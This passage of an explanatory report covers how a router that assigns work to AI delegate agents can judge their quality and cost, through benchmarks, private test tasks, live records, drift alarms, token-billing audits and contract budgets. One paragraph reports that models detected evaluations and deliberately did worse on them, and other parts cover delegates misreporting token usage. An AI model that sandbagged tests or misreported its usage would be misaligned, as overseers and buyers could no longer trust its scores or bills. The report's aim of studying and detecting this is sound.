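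Once a test question and its answer are on the web, they may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well by remembering the answer. Test designers respond by using material that was never public. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming problems from private code, which the testing company Artificial Analysis now uses in place of the older SWE-Bench Pro. However, outsiders can't check questions that are kept secret. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of relying on evaluators that hide part of their method.

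A provider can also take a test many times and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that this was possible on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Companies could enter several versions of a model privately and publish the rating of the one they preferred, and Meta entered 27 before it released Llama 4. To see how much a rating depends on chance, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies received 1,069 and 1,052 points, and four other models ranked between them.

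LMArena, the company that runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, and that any provider could test as many versions as the site had room for. The two sides disagree most about how much a provider gains. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of quality, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with an 11-point lead wins 51.6% of comparisons and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the site and several of the researchers work at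 Cohere, which competes on it.

LMArena also argued that the gain disappears as new votes come in, and promised that if a provider had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. A score on a delegate's card is not corrected by new votes in this way. Suppose a delegate has a true quality of 0.80, and its provider tests it ten times on 100 fresh questions each time. The best of the ten results will average about 0.86, which is higher than an honest delegate's 0.85. The published score is a real test result, but the router never receives the other nine.

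Training on similar questions can raise a model's test score without making it more useful for other tasks. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style questions, the win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data and 49.9% with 70%, but the added data brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge and doesn't represent the live site. This limits what can be concluded about Chatbot Arena from the experiment, but the same problem affects a router that relies on any test providers can practise for.

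Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which advanced models detected evaluations and sometimes deliberately did worse on them. A delegate looking for work has more reason to do well on a test and then take less care over ordinary tasks. The experiments show that models can recognise tests under controlled conditions, but not how much this distorts the scores routers use.

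### The same model in a different setup

A benchmark score measures a model together with its setup, which includes the instructions, the tools and the program that controls the model's steps. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive games. The model scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. A card that listed "ARC-AGI-3: 100%" without the setup would be accurate but could easily mislead a router.

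An unchanged setup can score differently from one run to the next. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) tested whether models could improve their own setup, or harness, on ARC-AGI-3. Repeated runs of one harness gave scores with a standard deviation of about 4 points. The effect of the models' revisions varied much more, with a standard deviation of 11.9 points across 27 separate attempts. With that many attempts, the study could reliably detect only an average improvement of 6.4 points or more. The researchers estimated that detecting an improvement of about 3 points would take 126 attempts and cost $85,000.

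Some testers make models easier to compare by giving them all the same setup, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* does. But a delegate has its own instructions and tools, so a published score for qwen3:8b is only a first estimate for a delegate that runs it.

### Private test tasks

A router's owner can avoid most of these problems by testing the whole delegate on tasks like those the router handles. Before sending the real contract, the caller sends a task whose answer it already knows. Mittal calls this task a challenge, or canary. The provider can't have practised on the questions, and the result covers the delegate's instructions and tools as well as its model.

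Writing good tasks from scratch takes a lot of work. For the programming benchmark in Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, experienced software maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. Most companies can create tasks with far less effort because they have finished work on file. The company with the contract renewal could use old agreements that its lawyers have already summarized. It should choose them at random from the kind of agreement it expects to send, including the long and awkward ones, and decide what counts as a good summary before it sees any answers.

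Sending a test task also reveals it to the provider, which may keep a copy. The provider doesn't receive the official answer, but it could work one out and prepare for the next test. The company therefore needs a stock of tasks so it can retire used ones. It should also remove names and other confidential details from each task, as long as this doesn't make the task easier.

Suppose the company sends the same 60 agreements to each of its three candidates, and a lawyer spends ten minutes marking each summary as good or bad. The marking takes 30 hours. The table gives possible results and the range of true quality reasonably compatible with each. The last column applies the rule quality − λ × cost, using λ = 0.04 and the response times on the cards.

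| Delegate | Good summaries | Measured quality | 95% range | Quality − 0.04 × seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 51 of 60 | 0.85 | 0.74 to 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Coding model | 47 of 60 | 0.78 | 0.66 to 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Small model | 34 of 60 | 0.57 | 0.44 to 0.68 | 0.53 |

The small model is clearly worse than the reasoning model. If the small model's provider had claimed 0.75, the company would have good reason to reject the claim, because a delegate that good would almost never produce as few as 34 good summaries out of 60. After 30 hours of the lawyer's time, the company can eliminate the worst candidate but still can't tell whether the reasoning model is better than the coding model.

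### How many tasks a test needs

To compare two delegates with true success rates p₁ and p₂, a tester needs about

tasks per delegate = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 comes from two conventional standards. When two delegates are equally good, the test should wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time. When there is a real difference of the stated size, the test should detect it 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. For success rates of 0.85 and 0.80, the formula gives

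7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.16) / 0.0025 ≈ 900

| True success rates | Tasks needed per delegate |
|---|---|
| 0.85 and 0.55 | 33 |
| 0.85 and 0.70 | 120 |
| 0.85 and 0.75 | 250 |
| 0.85 and 0.80 | 900 |
| 0.85 and 0.83 | 5,300 |

Halving the gap between two success rates roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed to tell them apart, because the gap is squared in the formula. A benchmark with 113 problems, such as DeepSWE, can just about distinguish 0.85 from 0.70. The difference between 0.85 and 0.83 on two cards means very little if each score comes from a few hundred questions.

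Giving both delegates the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed to detect a gap between them. The formula assumes that their results are unrelated, but delegates often succeed or fail on the same tasks, and only the tasks on which they differ help to rank them. If the better delegate alone succeeds on 7.5% of tasks and the other alone succeeds on 2.5%, the gap is still 0.05, but about 310 shared tasks are enough to detect it. Running the same 30 questions ten times gives a precise score for those questions, but they may happen to suit one delegate, so it is not a substitute for running 300 different questions.

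A router doesn't always need this much certainty to choose well. If it tests delegates with true success rates of 0.85 and 0.80 on 100 tasks each, the worse one scores higher about 15% of the time, and choosing it lowers quality by only 0.05 per task. In the contract example, the coding model's faster response reduces the loss to 0.01. Marking 1,800 test summaries to avoid that loss would be worthwhile only if the company sent out a great many contracts. A short test is enough to keep the company from choosing the small model by mistake, which would cause a much larger loss.

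### Records of live work

A live record uses the router's own tasks, so there is no doubt about whether they resemble the work. Somebody or something still has to mark the results. The router can then keep a running average for each delegate, with more weight on recent tasks:

new record = (1 − w) × old record + w × latest result

Here the latest result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and w is the weight on the latest task. Prakash doesn't specify how much weight the LLM Delegate Protocol's runtime_observed scores give recent calls.

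A larger w lets the record adapt faster but makes it less accurate. With w at 0.1, the record of a delegate whose true quality is 0.85 is typically off by about 0.08, more than the gap between the reasoning model and the coding model. If quality suddenly drops, the record moves halfway to the new level within seven tasks. With w at 0.01, the typical error is only about 0.03, but moving halfway takes 69 tasks.

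Unlike a test, a live record includes results only for the delegates the router chose, so it doesn't show how the others would have done on the same task. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the gambler who learns only about the slot machines he plays. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes a router that learns from only the score and cost of the model it chose.

A router that always picks the delegate with the highest record can therefore lose a good one permanently. Suppose the current favourite has a record of 0.80 over many tasks, and a newcomer with a true success rate of 0.85 gets five trial tasks. The newcomer has about a one in six chance of succeeding at three or fewer, which would leave it with a record of 0.60 or less. The router would then stop using it, so its record could not recover. An undeserved high record corrects itself, because the delegate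 keeps getting work until its failures bring the record down.

To avoid this, the router has to send some tasks to delegates it knows little about. The simplest way is to choose a delegate at random for a small share of tasks. Li, Zhou and Wu (2026), in *FlyRoute*, use a more selective rule at Huawei, where a router assigns technical questions to four specialist agents. After its normal choice, the router can also send the question to up to two other agents, choosing those with the highest value of

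exploration value = U × R × [1 + 0.5 × (1 − R)]

U is 1 / (1 + √successes), so it falls as the agent's recorded successes increase, from 1/3 after four to 1/11 after 100. R measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the question resembles ones the agent has already answered well. Multiplying by R keeps the router from sending an agent questions it has little chance of answering just because the agent is new. The last factor slightly favours questions that aren't near copies of old ones.

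After 500 questions, a router using this rule picked the right specialist 84.1% of the time, compared with 81.1% for one that never explored and 82.0% for one that chose the extra agents at random. After 7,211 questions, the advantage over no exploration had shrunk from 3.0 points to 1.3. Exploration was most useful early on, when the records were short, and it requires the company to pay for up to two extra answers to each question.

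A delegate can build an impressive record on easy work. Suppose delegates C and D have each completed 100 summaries.

| Delegate | Short notices | Long agreements | Overall record |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 76 of 80 good (95%) | 10 of 20 good (50%) | 86% |
| D | 20 of 20 good (100%) | 56 of 80 good (70%) | 76% |

D did better on both kinds of document, but C has the higher overall record because most of its work was easy. A router that uses the overall record will send a 90-page agreement to C instead of D. A provider could inflate its record by accepting only easy tasks, and a router can distort the records without dishonesty if it saves the hard tasks for the delegate it rates highest. Separate records for each kind of task reduce the problem, but each record then contains fewer results.

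Automatic judges introduce another error. Suppose a language model marks the summaries and passes 95% of the good ones, but also 30% of the bad ones. A delegate with a true quality of 0.85 then gets a record of about 0.85, but one with a true quality of 0.55 gets about 0.66, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.30 to about 0.20. Distinguishing 0.85 from 0.80 would take about 2,000 tasks per delegate instead of 900. These figures assume that the judge has the same error rates for every delegate. If it scores one delegate higher for its fluent style, more tasks won't correct the ranking and will only increase the router's confidence in it.

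A person can re-mark a random sample of the judge's decisions to estimate both error rates. The effect of these errors depends on how the router uses the marks. In Li and colleagues' system, a judge decides which past answers the router can use as examples. Removing the judge lowered final accuracy by only 1.4 points, from 89.8% to 88.4%.

### Do routers that learn from results choose better?

Experiments from 2026 compare routers that have measured results with routers that have only names or descriptions. Zhou and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 assign 2,919 coding tasks to eight models, with and without success rates from 7,080 earlier tasks. They also built a router that checks finished work and remembers the results. Li and colleagues started with the developers' descriptions of the four agents, then let the router learn from live questions. *OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026)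 is a company's report on the commercial router it sells, which chose among ten models. In *Partial Routing*, Arya and Jain (2026) had agents build web applications, with the work divided between an expensive model and a cheap one.

| Study and measure | Names or descriptions only | Results measured in advance | Learning from live results | Always the same model | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
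| Zhou and colleagues, average score on coding tasks | 41.4 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 43.8 | 57.0 |
| Li and colleagues, questions sent to the right agent | 72.6% | not tested | 89.8% | not tested | 100% |
| Bao and colleagues, score combining accuracy and cost | not tested | 72.1 | 69.8 to 70.7 | 70.3 | 80.7 |
| Arya and Jain, score for web applications | 60.5 | 78.5 | not tested | 70.2 | 71.0 |

Measured results beat descriptions in every study that compared the two. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, Sonnet chose which model should handle each coding task. Without any data, its choices were less than 3 points better than random ones and worse than always using Claude Opus 4.6. Telling Sonnet the kind of task helped only when it also had the models' success rates. A simple table that listed the best model for each kind of task scored 47.5, almost as well as Sonnet with the success rates, so most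 of Sonnet's improvement came from the data.

Learning from live results added less. Zhou and colleagues' own router gained a further 2.3 points, but it started with the earlier success rates, so its score of 50.0 doesn't come from live learning alone. Two standard learning methods that also started from the earlier data and updated after each task scored 46.5 and 46.8, slightly below the simple table.

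The router with a memory had a larger advantage when Zhou and colleagues tested the routers on programming tasks that required many steps, unlike the short tasks behind the earlier scores. It reached 62.5%, compared with 31% for random choice. Several small routers trained on the earlier scores did worse than random choice, reaching only 9% to 21%. But GPT-5.4 working alone solved 75.0% of the same tasks in a later run, so sending every task to that model would have been the best policy.

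In the Huawei study, the developers' descriptions worked badly for some agents. The router recognised only 37.4% of the questions meant for the server hardware agent. Adding five sample questions per agent raised this to 69.1%, and live learning raised it to 81.3%. These percentages measure whether questions reached the right department's agent, not whether the answers were good. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), which tests systems whose pool of agents keeps changing, found that selecting agents more accurately didn't consistently improve the finished work.

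Bao and colleagues show how much a router loses when it sees results only from the models it chose. Four routers that learned this way from the start did barely better, or no better, than always using DeepSeek-chat, the best single model for the purpose. The router that scored 72.1 had first learned from questions that all ten models had answered. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) also found that routers had smaller losses when they could observe every model's result. A private test gives the router results from every model, which is a good reason to run one before relying on live records.

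Arya and Jain's 18-point gap between descriptions and measured results overstates the value of measuring. The router that read descriptions had to choose one model for the whole application, while the other system could split the work. When the expensive model divided the work without measured results, it scored 75.6, so the measurements added about 3 points, for about $30 of preparation. On a second set of tasks, the measured system passed 61% and the router that read descriptions passed 50%, but with 23 tasks run twice each, the difference is only five runs out of 46. A language model judged the quality of each part of the work, and repeating the judging changed the marks by at most 0.3 out of 10, which shows that the judge was consistent but not that its marks were correct.

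Across a wider range of tasks, the gains from routing are modest. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods using 33 models and 21 sets of questions, and found that several recent methods, including commercial ones, didn't reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the average scores: 48.8 for random choice, 68.0 for the best single model, 71.9 for the best router and 91.6 for a perfect choice on every question. The best router achieved about a sixth of the possible improvement over the best single model. Some of the remaining improvement may be unattainable, because when 33 models answer, one will sometimes be right by luck. According to earlier work cited in *The Routing Plateau* (2026), a router that copies what worked on the most similar past questions can match far more elaborate ones. For most owners, collecting good results is a better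 use of money than building a clever router.

### When a score goes out of date

A test result describes the delegate on the day of the test. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes that a provider may make later, including further training, quantisation, replacing the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it, and rewriting the hidden instructions. Any of these can change quality, so a router that learns of one should discard the old score. It should do the same if the delegate gets a new tool or a different limit on how long the model reasons. A change of server or supporting software is less likely to matter, so a short retest should be enough. A lower price doesn't affect the score.

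The score can also become irrelevant even if the delegate doesn't change. If the company tested 20-page agreements and starts sending 90-page ones, it needs a new test. Mittal proposes that a card state the benchmark, its size and date, the model version and an expiry date. The paper's example is a reliability of 0.91 that falls for texts longer than about 8,000 tokens and is valid for 30 days. A new model version would immediately invalidate the earlier evidence.

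These rules depend on providers announcing their changes, and many don't. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 model services from ten companies every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per service per year. At that rate, a service has about a 7% chance of changing within 30 days and a 58% chance within a year. The rate differed greatly between companies. None confirmed a particular change, although one said it made changes regularly.

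Their method sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for repeating 100 algebra questions every hour. But only 23% of the services they could reach through one large gateway returned these probabilities, and a delegate that returns only finished work doesn't provide them either. An alarm from this method, like one from comparing old and new answers, is only a reason to run a proper test.

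If the router's owner can't see the probabilities, it can repeat a small test instead. Suppose the reasoning model's true quality is 0.85, and the company sends it 20 test agreements every week, taken from a larger stock and mixed with ordinary work. The company treats 13 or fewer good summaries as an alarm.

| True quality this week | Chance of an alarm | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
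| 0.85 (no change) | 2% | 46 weeks |
| 0.80 | 9% | 12 weeks |
| 0.70 | 39% | 2.6 weeks |
| 0.55 (the small model's level) | 87% | 1.1 weeks |

The test would quickly detect that a provider had replaced the reasoning model with something as weak as the small model. Detecting a drop to 0.80 would usually take months, but that drop does much less harm.

A running total, which statisticians call a CUSUM chart, combines the results of several weeks. Each week the company adds the number of bad summaries, subtracts four, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. An unchanged delegate averages three bad summaries a week, so the total stays near zero. If the company raises the alarm when the total reaches five, a false alarm occurs about once in 120 weeks instead of once in 46. A drop to 0.70 triggers the alarm after 3 weeks on average, only slightly longer than before. Three consecutive weeks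 with six, five and six bad summaries would not trigger the first rule, but they bring the total to 2, 3 and then 5.

MarginLab's public tracker gives Anthropic's coding agent about 50 programming tasks a day. With so few tasks, a single day's score can easily be 14 points too high or too low, but over a month the errors largely average out. A forum post by qwesr123, *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, pointed out a statistically significant drop of about 4% over the previous month.

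An alarm should lead to a larger test before the router drops the delegate. If a company monitors 50 unchanged delegates with the first weekly rule, it will get about one false alarm every week. Dropping a delegate each time would punish honest providers for bad luck, and the dropped delegates would get no further work with which to improve their records. The router can send important contracts elsewhere while it gives the suspect delegate another 60 agreements, which are enough to distinguish a fall to 0.55 from an unlucky week.

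## Establishing what a delegate will cost

A provider can state its price exactly, but the bill also depends on how much work the delegate does, which varies from task to task. A delegate that charges by the token costs more when it reasons at length, calls many tools, or fails and has to start again.

### What each kind of cost entry leaves out

| Cost entry | Example | What the router still doesn't know |
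|---|---|---|
| Label | "medium" | What the provider counts as medium, and whether it means the price of a token or of a whole task |
| Price per token | $2 per million output tokens | How many tokens the task will take |
| Median response time | 5,000 milliseconds | The price, and how long the slower half of the tasks take |
| Quote for the task | $0.05 for this summary | How much effort the delegate will make for the money |

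The three cost labels in the LLM Delegate Protocol can't convey much about current prices. *Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026) lists output prices from $0.50 per million tokens for Haiku 5.5 to $50 for GPT-6 Astra. Even if every provider agreed to split that hundredfold range into three bands, each with the same ratio between its highest and lowest price, the most expensive delegate with a given label could charge more than four times as much as the cheapest.

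Providers usually charge different prices for different kinds of token. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens, $50 per million output tokens and $1 per million cached input tokens, which the provider has kept from an earlier request. *h1* (2026), a study of automated theorem proving, reports that an output token can cost 100 times as much as a cached input token, so two systems that use the same number of tokens can have very different bills. The number of tokens in a text also depends on the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The research firm SemiAnalysis called a new tokenizer the most critical pricing change in one model update, because it can change the bill while the listed price stays the same.

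Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before answering. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) treats this setting as one of the terms of purchase and notes that leaving it unspecified means something different for each model. A card with a price but no effort setting is therefore incomplete. The names of the settings can also mislead. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), one model cost $2.81 per 1,000 calls at "medium" effort and $1.91 at "high", because it reasoned for longer at medium. The estimate used only 20 conversations, so the difference could be due to chance.

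### Cost per success

Suppose delegate A charges $2 per million output tokens and delegate B charges $6. If the router notices every failure and tries again, and each attempt has the same chance of success, it needs 1 / (success rate) attempts on average. So

cost per success = price per token × mean tokens per attempt / success rate

| | Delegate A | Delegate B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $2 | $6 |
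| Mean tokens per attempt | 12,000 | 2,500 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.024 | $0.015 |
| Success rate | 60% | 90% |
| Cost per success | $0.040 | $0.017 |

A router that read "low" on A's card and "medium" on B's would choose the delegate that costs more than twice as much per good summary. Improving A's success rate wouldn't fix this, since A would still cost $0.024 per good summary if it never failed. A would have to use fewer than 5,000 tokens per attempt.

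The mean has to include failed attempts. If A uses 9,000 tokens on its good summaries and 16,500 on its bad ones, it averages 12,000. If a provider published only the 9,000, A's cost per success would look like $0.030. Failures often use more tokens. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues ran eight models on 500 software problems, four times each. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. The unsolved problems were presumably harder, but the researchers also suspect that models can't tell when to give up. *OckBench* (2025) likewise found that models often reasoned at length on problems they almost never solved. A benchmark that reports cost should therefore count failed attempts, as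 *h1* does where its data allow.

B is cheaper for short agreements, but input charges can make A cheaper for long ones. A 90-page agreement might come to 60,000 tokens. If A charges $0.50 per million input tokens and B charges $1.50, reading the agreement costs $0.03 with A and $0.09 with B. The cost per success is then $0.090 for A and $0.117 for B.

Finding the failures also costs money. If a lawyer who costs $120 an hour spends ten minutes checking each summary, every attempt costs another $20. A good summary then costs about $33 from A and $22 from B, and the difference comes almost entirely from the success rates. If nobody checks, the company uses the bad summaries instead of replacing them. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) accounts for this by putting a dollar price on each error and on waiting time. If a bad summary does $10 of damage on average, A's errors cost the company $4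 per task and B's cost $1, while the tokens cost a few cents.

A router that retries until it succeeds can compare delegates by cost per success alone. A router that accepts the first answer should use cost per attempt in the rule quality − λ × cost, because using cost per success would penalise each delegate twice for the same failures.

### Listed prices and real bills

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the listed prices of eight reasoning models with the cost of running them on 11,872 questions in nine sets. The listed price is the input price plus the output price. Comparing every pair of models on each set gave 252 comparisons, and in 55 of them (21.8%) the model with the lower listed price cost more to run. In a revised version published in May 2026, which covers 12 kinds of task, including work by agents, the share rose to 32%.

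The first version has a clear example.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Listed price per million tokens, input plus output | $15.75 | $3.50 |
| Bill for all nine sets | $527 | $643 |
| Bill for MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | $35 | $219 |
| Bill for SimpleQA (short factual questions) | $69 | $16 |

The main cause of the reversals was hidden reasoning, which providers charge for as output. Gemini used about 209 million reasoning tokens and GPT-5.2 about 34 million. On one lottery problem that both models solved correctly, Gemini used 11,749 reasoning tokens and GPT-5.2 used 461. When the researchers left reasoning out of the bills, 70% of the reversals disappeared. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning made up 94.7% of the cost of generated tokens in the median run with reasoning switched on. An agent's cost also depends on how many steps it takes, and Chen and colleagues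 found that one model could take ten times as many as another on the same task.

Some of these reversals reflect the settings as much as the models. GPT-5.2 ran at high effort, GPT-5 Mini at medium, and Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning. In the most extreme reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku, which had a higher listed price. *The Price of Thinking* also notes that the study analyses cost separately from quality. A model that cost more may have answered more questions correctly, so the study doesn't establish which model is cheaper per correct answer.

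Listed prices are still useful for narrowing the choice, since they ranked the two models correctly in about two thirds of the later comparisons. In *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes a router for tasks that involve calling software tools, listed prices ranked the models in the same order as measured costs, except for the two cheapest. Qwen-3.5-9B had a lower listed price than GPT-5-nano but cost 29% more per query, because its tokenizer split the input into about twice as many tokens and it generated more output.

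The private test in the previous section also measures cost, because 60 test agreements produce 60 bills for each delegate. The bills will vary a lot. When Chen and colleagues ran the same mathematics questions six times on three models, the longest run used on average 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and 9.7 times as many in the worst case. If the standard deviation of the bills is as large as their mean, 60 bills determine the average to within about 25%. This is precise enough to detect a gap like the one on MMLU-Pro, where Gemini's bill was six times GPT-5.2's.

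The bill for a single task is much harder to predict. Chen and colleagues found that predicting costs from the length of the question was hardly better than assuming the average every time. Using the costs of the five most similar past questions reduced the error by 23%. The delegate's own forecast is a weak guide too. Bai and colleagues let each model inspect the software before estimating how many tokens a repair would take. The correlation between forecast and actual use was never above 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate. The forecasts also cost money, from less than 6% of the cost of the task for GPT-5.2 to more than twice the cost of the task for two older Claude models.

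### Why a buyer can't check the token count

The provider usually both sets the price and reports the number of tokens. Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, point out that a model can split the same text into tokens in more than one way. If it writes "Damascus" as two tokens, for example, the provider could charge for four, and the buyer would still receive the same word.

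A provider could make its card look cheaper by listing a lower price per token and reporting more tokens for each task. Suppose a competitor offers the same model as delegate B for $4.80 per million tokens instead of $6, but reports 3,125 tokens for each summary instead of 2,500. Both charge $0.015 per summary, but a router that compares listed prices per token will choose the competitor.

Hidden reasoning is even harder to check, because the buyer doesn't have the text. Providers withhold it partly to stop competitors from using it to train similar models. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a response from OpenAI's o4-mini billed at 2,950 output tokens. The buyer could count only 326 of them, because the other 2,624 were hidden reasoning.

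A provider can also overcharge without misreporting anything. Some services run a model several times on the same question and return the most common answer. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) examines how a provider could generate more answers than it needs and charge for the extra ones. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns of "call inflation" as well as token inflation, where an agent's bill includes unnecessary calls to models and tools. These papers show that providers could profit from overcharging, but they don't measure how many do.

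### What token audits can detect

Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a test for visible text. For each answer, an auditor calculates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text, and subtracts this from the number the provider reported. The auditor then updates a running measure of evidence, which starts at 1:

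new evidence = old evidence × (1 + k × excess tokens)

Here k is a small number that sets how strongly each answer counts. If the provider is honest, the excess averages zero, so the evidence does not tend to grow and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor therefore reports the provider if the evidence reaches 20. In experiments with several open models, the test detected dishonest reporting within about 70 answers. The auditor needs the model's probability for each possible next token, which an outsider can compute for an open model but not for a closed one.

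Two other methods estimate the amount of hidden reasoning. In *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the provider computes a numerical fingerprint of every hidden token and commits to the whole set before the audit. A third party samples some fingerprints to check the token count and whether the reasoning is relevant to the answer. Wang, Sun and colleagues instead trained a model, PALACE, to estimate the amount of reasoning from the question and answer alone.

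| Method | Tokens covered | What the auditor needs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velasco and colleagues | Visible | The model's next-token probabilities | Detection within about 70 answers, with false alarms below 5% |
| Sun and colleagues | Hidden | Fingerprints computed by the provider | Up to 94.7% detection, but 40.1% when only a tenth of the tokens are forged |
| Wang and colleagues | Hidden | Examples of the provider's hidden reasoning, for training | Within 33% of the true count on about 60% of mathematics questions |

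An estimate that can be off by a third won't reveal that a provider has added 10% to a single bill. Errors partly cancel over many bills, and PALACE's best versions came within about 7% of the total for the mathematics questions. But both methods for hidden reasoning depend on material from the provider. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such audits can miss large overcharges, and that a reliable check needs independent evidence such as attested hardware, a cryptographic proof or a third party that repeats the computation.

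A router can choose a delegate without knowing the true token count by recording how many dollars each delegate charges per successful task. A provider that pads its counts then looks as expensive as one whose model uses that many tokens, and loses work accordingly. The router should give recent bills more weight, because a provider could charge honestly at first and start padding once it has regular customers.

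### Budgets in a delegation contract

The LLM Delegate Protocol lets a router state its limits in advance. When two agents open a session, the caller can propose a cost budget, and the delegate can accept it or adjust the terms. In the follow-up paper, Prakash adds a delegation contract that the router can send with a task. The sample contract is for a summary of a quarterly report in at most 300 words, including revenue figures. It sets limits of 6,000 tokens and $0.05, a deadline, and a maximum of two further levels of delegation.

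The contract also states what happens if the result breaks a limit. Under "fail closed", the router's software rejects the result and returns an error with the work attached. Under "fail open", it accepts the result and records the violation. In Prakash's example, a delegate under "fail closed" uses 8,200 tokens against the limit of 6,000. The software reports a violation, and the router can then read the summary, accept it anyway or send the task to a cheaper delegate.

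But by then the delegate has already used the tokens, because the router's software checks the budget only when the result arrives. The sample contract doesn't specify who pays for the extra 2,200. A delegate that doesn't support contracts ignores the limits. Prakash concedes that checks on the router's side can't detect every violation, because delegates can misreport their usage. The proposed remedies are limits enforced while the delegate is working, cryptographic receipts for the resources it uses, and a connection to the platform's billing system.

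Limits in tokens and in dollars can also conflict. An output of 8,200 tokens from B exceeds the token limit but costs $0.049, which is within the dollar limit. A usually produces 12,000 tokens, so it would exceed the token limit almost every time, even though those tokens cost only $0.024. When comparing delegates with different prices, a router should set the limit in dollars.

A budget limits how much a dishonest provider can overcharge, but it may also encourage the provider to charge up to the limit. With a budget of 6,000 tokens, a delegate that used 2,500 could report 5,900 and still pass the check. One that used 8,200 could report 6,000, giving up payment for the rest to avoid rejection. SemiAnalysis notes that a model given too restrictive a budget can take shortcuts or refuse the task. Bills from a private test can help set a limit that most honest attempts will meet.

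### Charging by the character, the task or the result

A provider has no reason to misreport tokens if its income doesn't depend on them. Velasco and colleagues prove that, among pricing rules that add up a price for each token, only those based on the characters in the text remove the incentive to misreport how the model split the text into tokens. A router can count the characters in a summary itself but not those in hidden reasoning, so character-based pricing solves the problem only for visible text.

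A fixed price for the whole task also covers hidden reasoning. The router gets the price in advance, and the provider bears the risk that the task takes more tokens than expected. A provider with thousands of customers can bear this risk more easily than a company with ten agreements, because expensive and cheap tasks average out. It still has to guard against customers who send only their longest agreements, perhaps by charging per page. Bai and colleagues conclude that pricing agents' work entirely in advance is still difficult, and expect charging by use to remain the most practical option until forecasts improve.

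A fixed price has a drawback for the router, because the provider keeps whatever it saves. Suppose B's provider rents its model at $6 per million tokens and charges customers $0.02 per summary. At 2,500 tokens per summary, it makes a profit of $0.005. If it cuts the model's reasoning so that each summary takes 1,000 tokens, its profit rises to $0.014, even if the success rate falls from 90% to 70%.

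Paying only for good summaries helps if the payment is large enough. At $0.02 per success, the provider still earns more by cutting the reasoning, $0.008 per attempt instead of $0.003. Full effort pays only if

payment per success > extra cost of full effort / extra chance of success

which here is $0.009 / 0.20, or $0.045. The company would therefore have to pay about $0.045 for each good summary, almost three times the $0.017 that B's tokens cost per success.

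## Relying on a third party's certificate

In the contract example, the company's lawyer spent 30 hours marking summaries from three delegates. If a hundred companies with similar contracts each ran that test, their lawyers would spend 3,000 hours finding out much the same thing. A certifier can instead run one larger test and give the provider a signed result for its card. This saves a lot of work, but every router then depends on the certifier being careful and honest, which the router can't observe.

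### What a certificate of ability must state

Suppose a certifier has the reasoning model summarise 200 agreements, and 170 of the summaries are good. A certificate that read only "certified for legal work" would be true, but it would need more entries to be of much use to the planning agent.

| Entry | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration tested | Digest of the weights, instructions, tools and settings | The provider shows the certificate but runs something else |
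| Task family | Summaries of liability and termination clauses in agreements of 10 to 40 pages | A router relies on it for a 90-page agreement |
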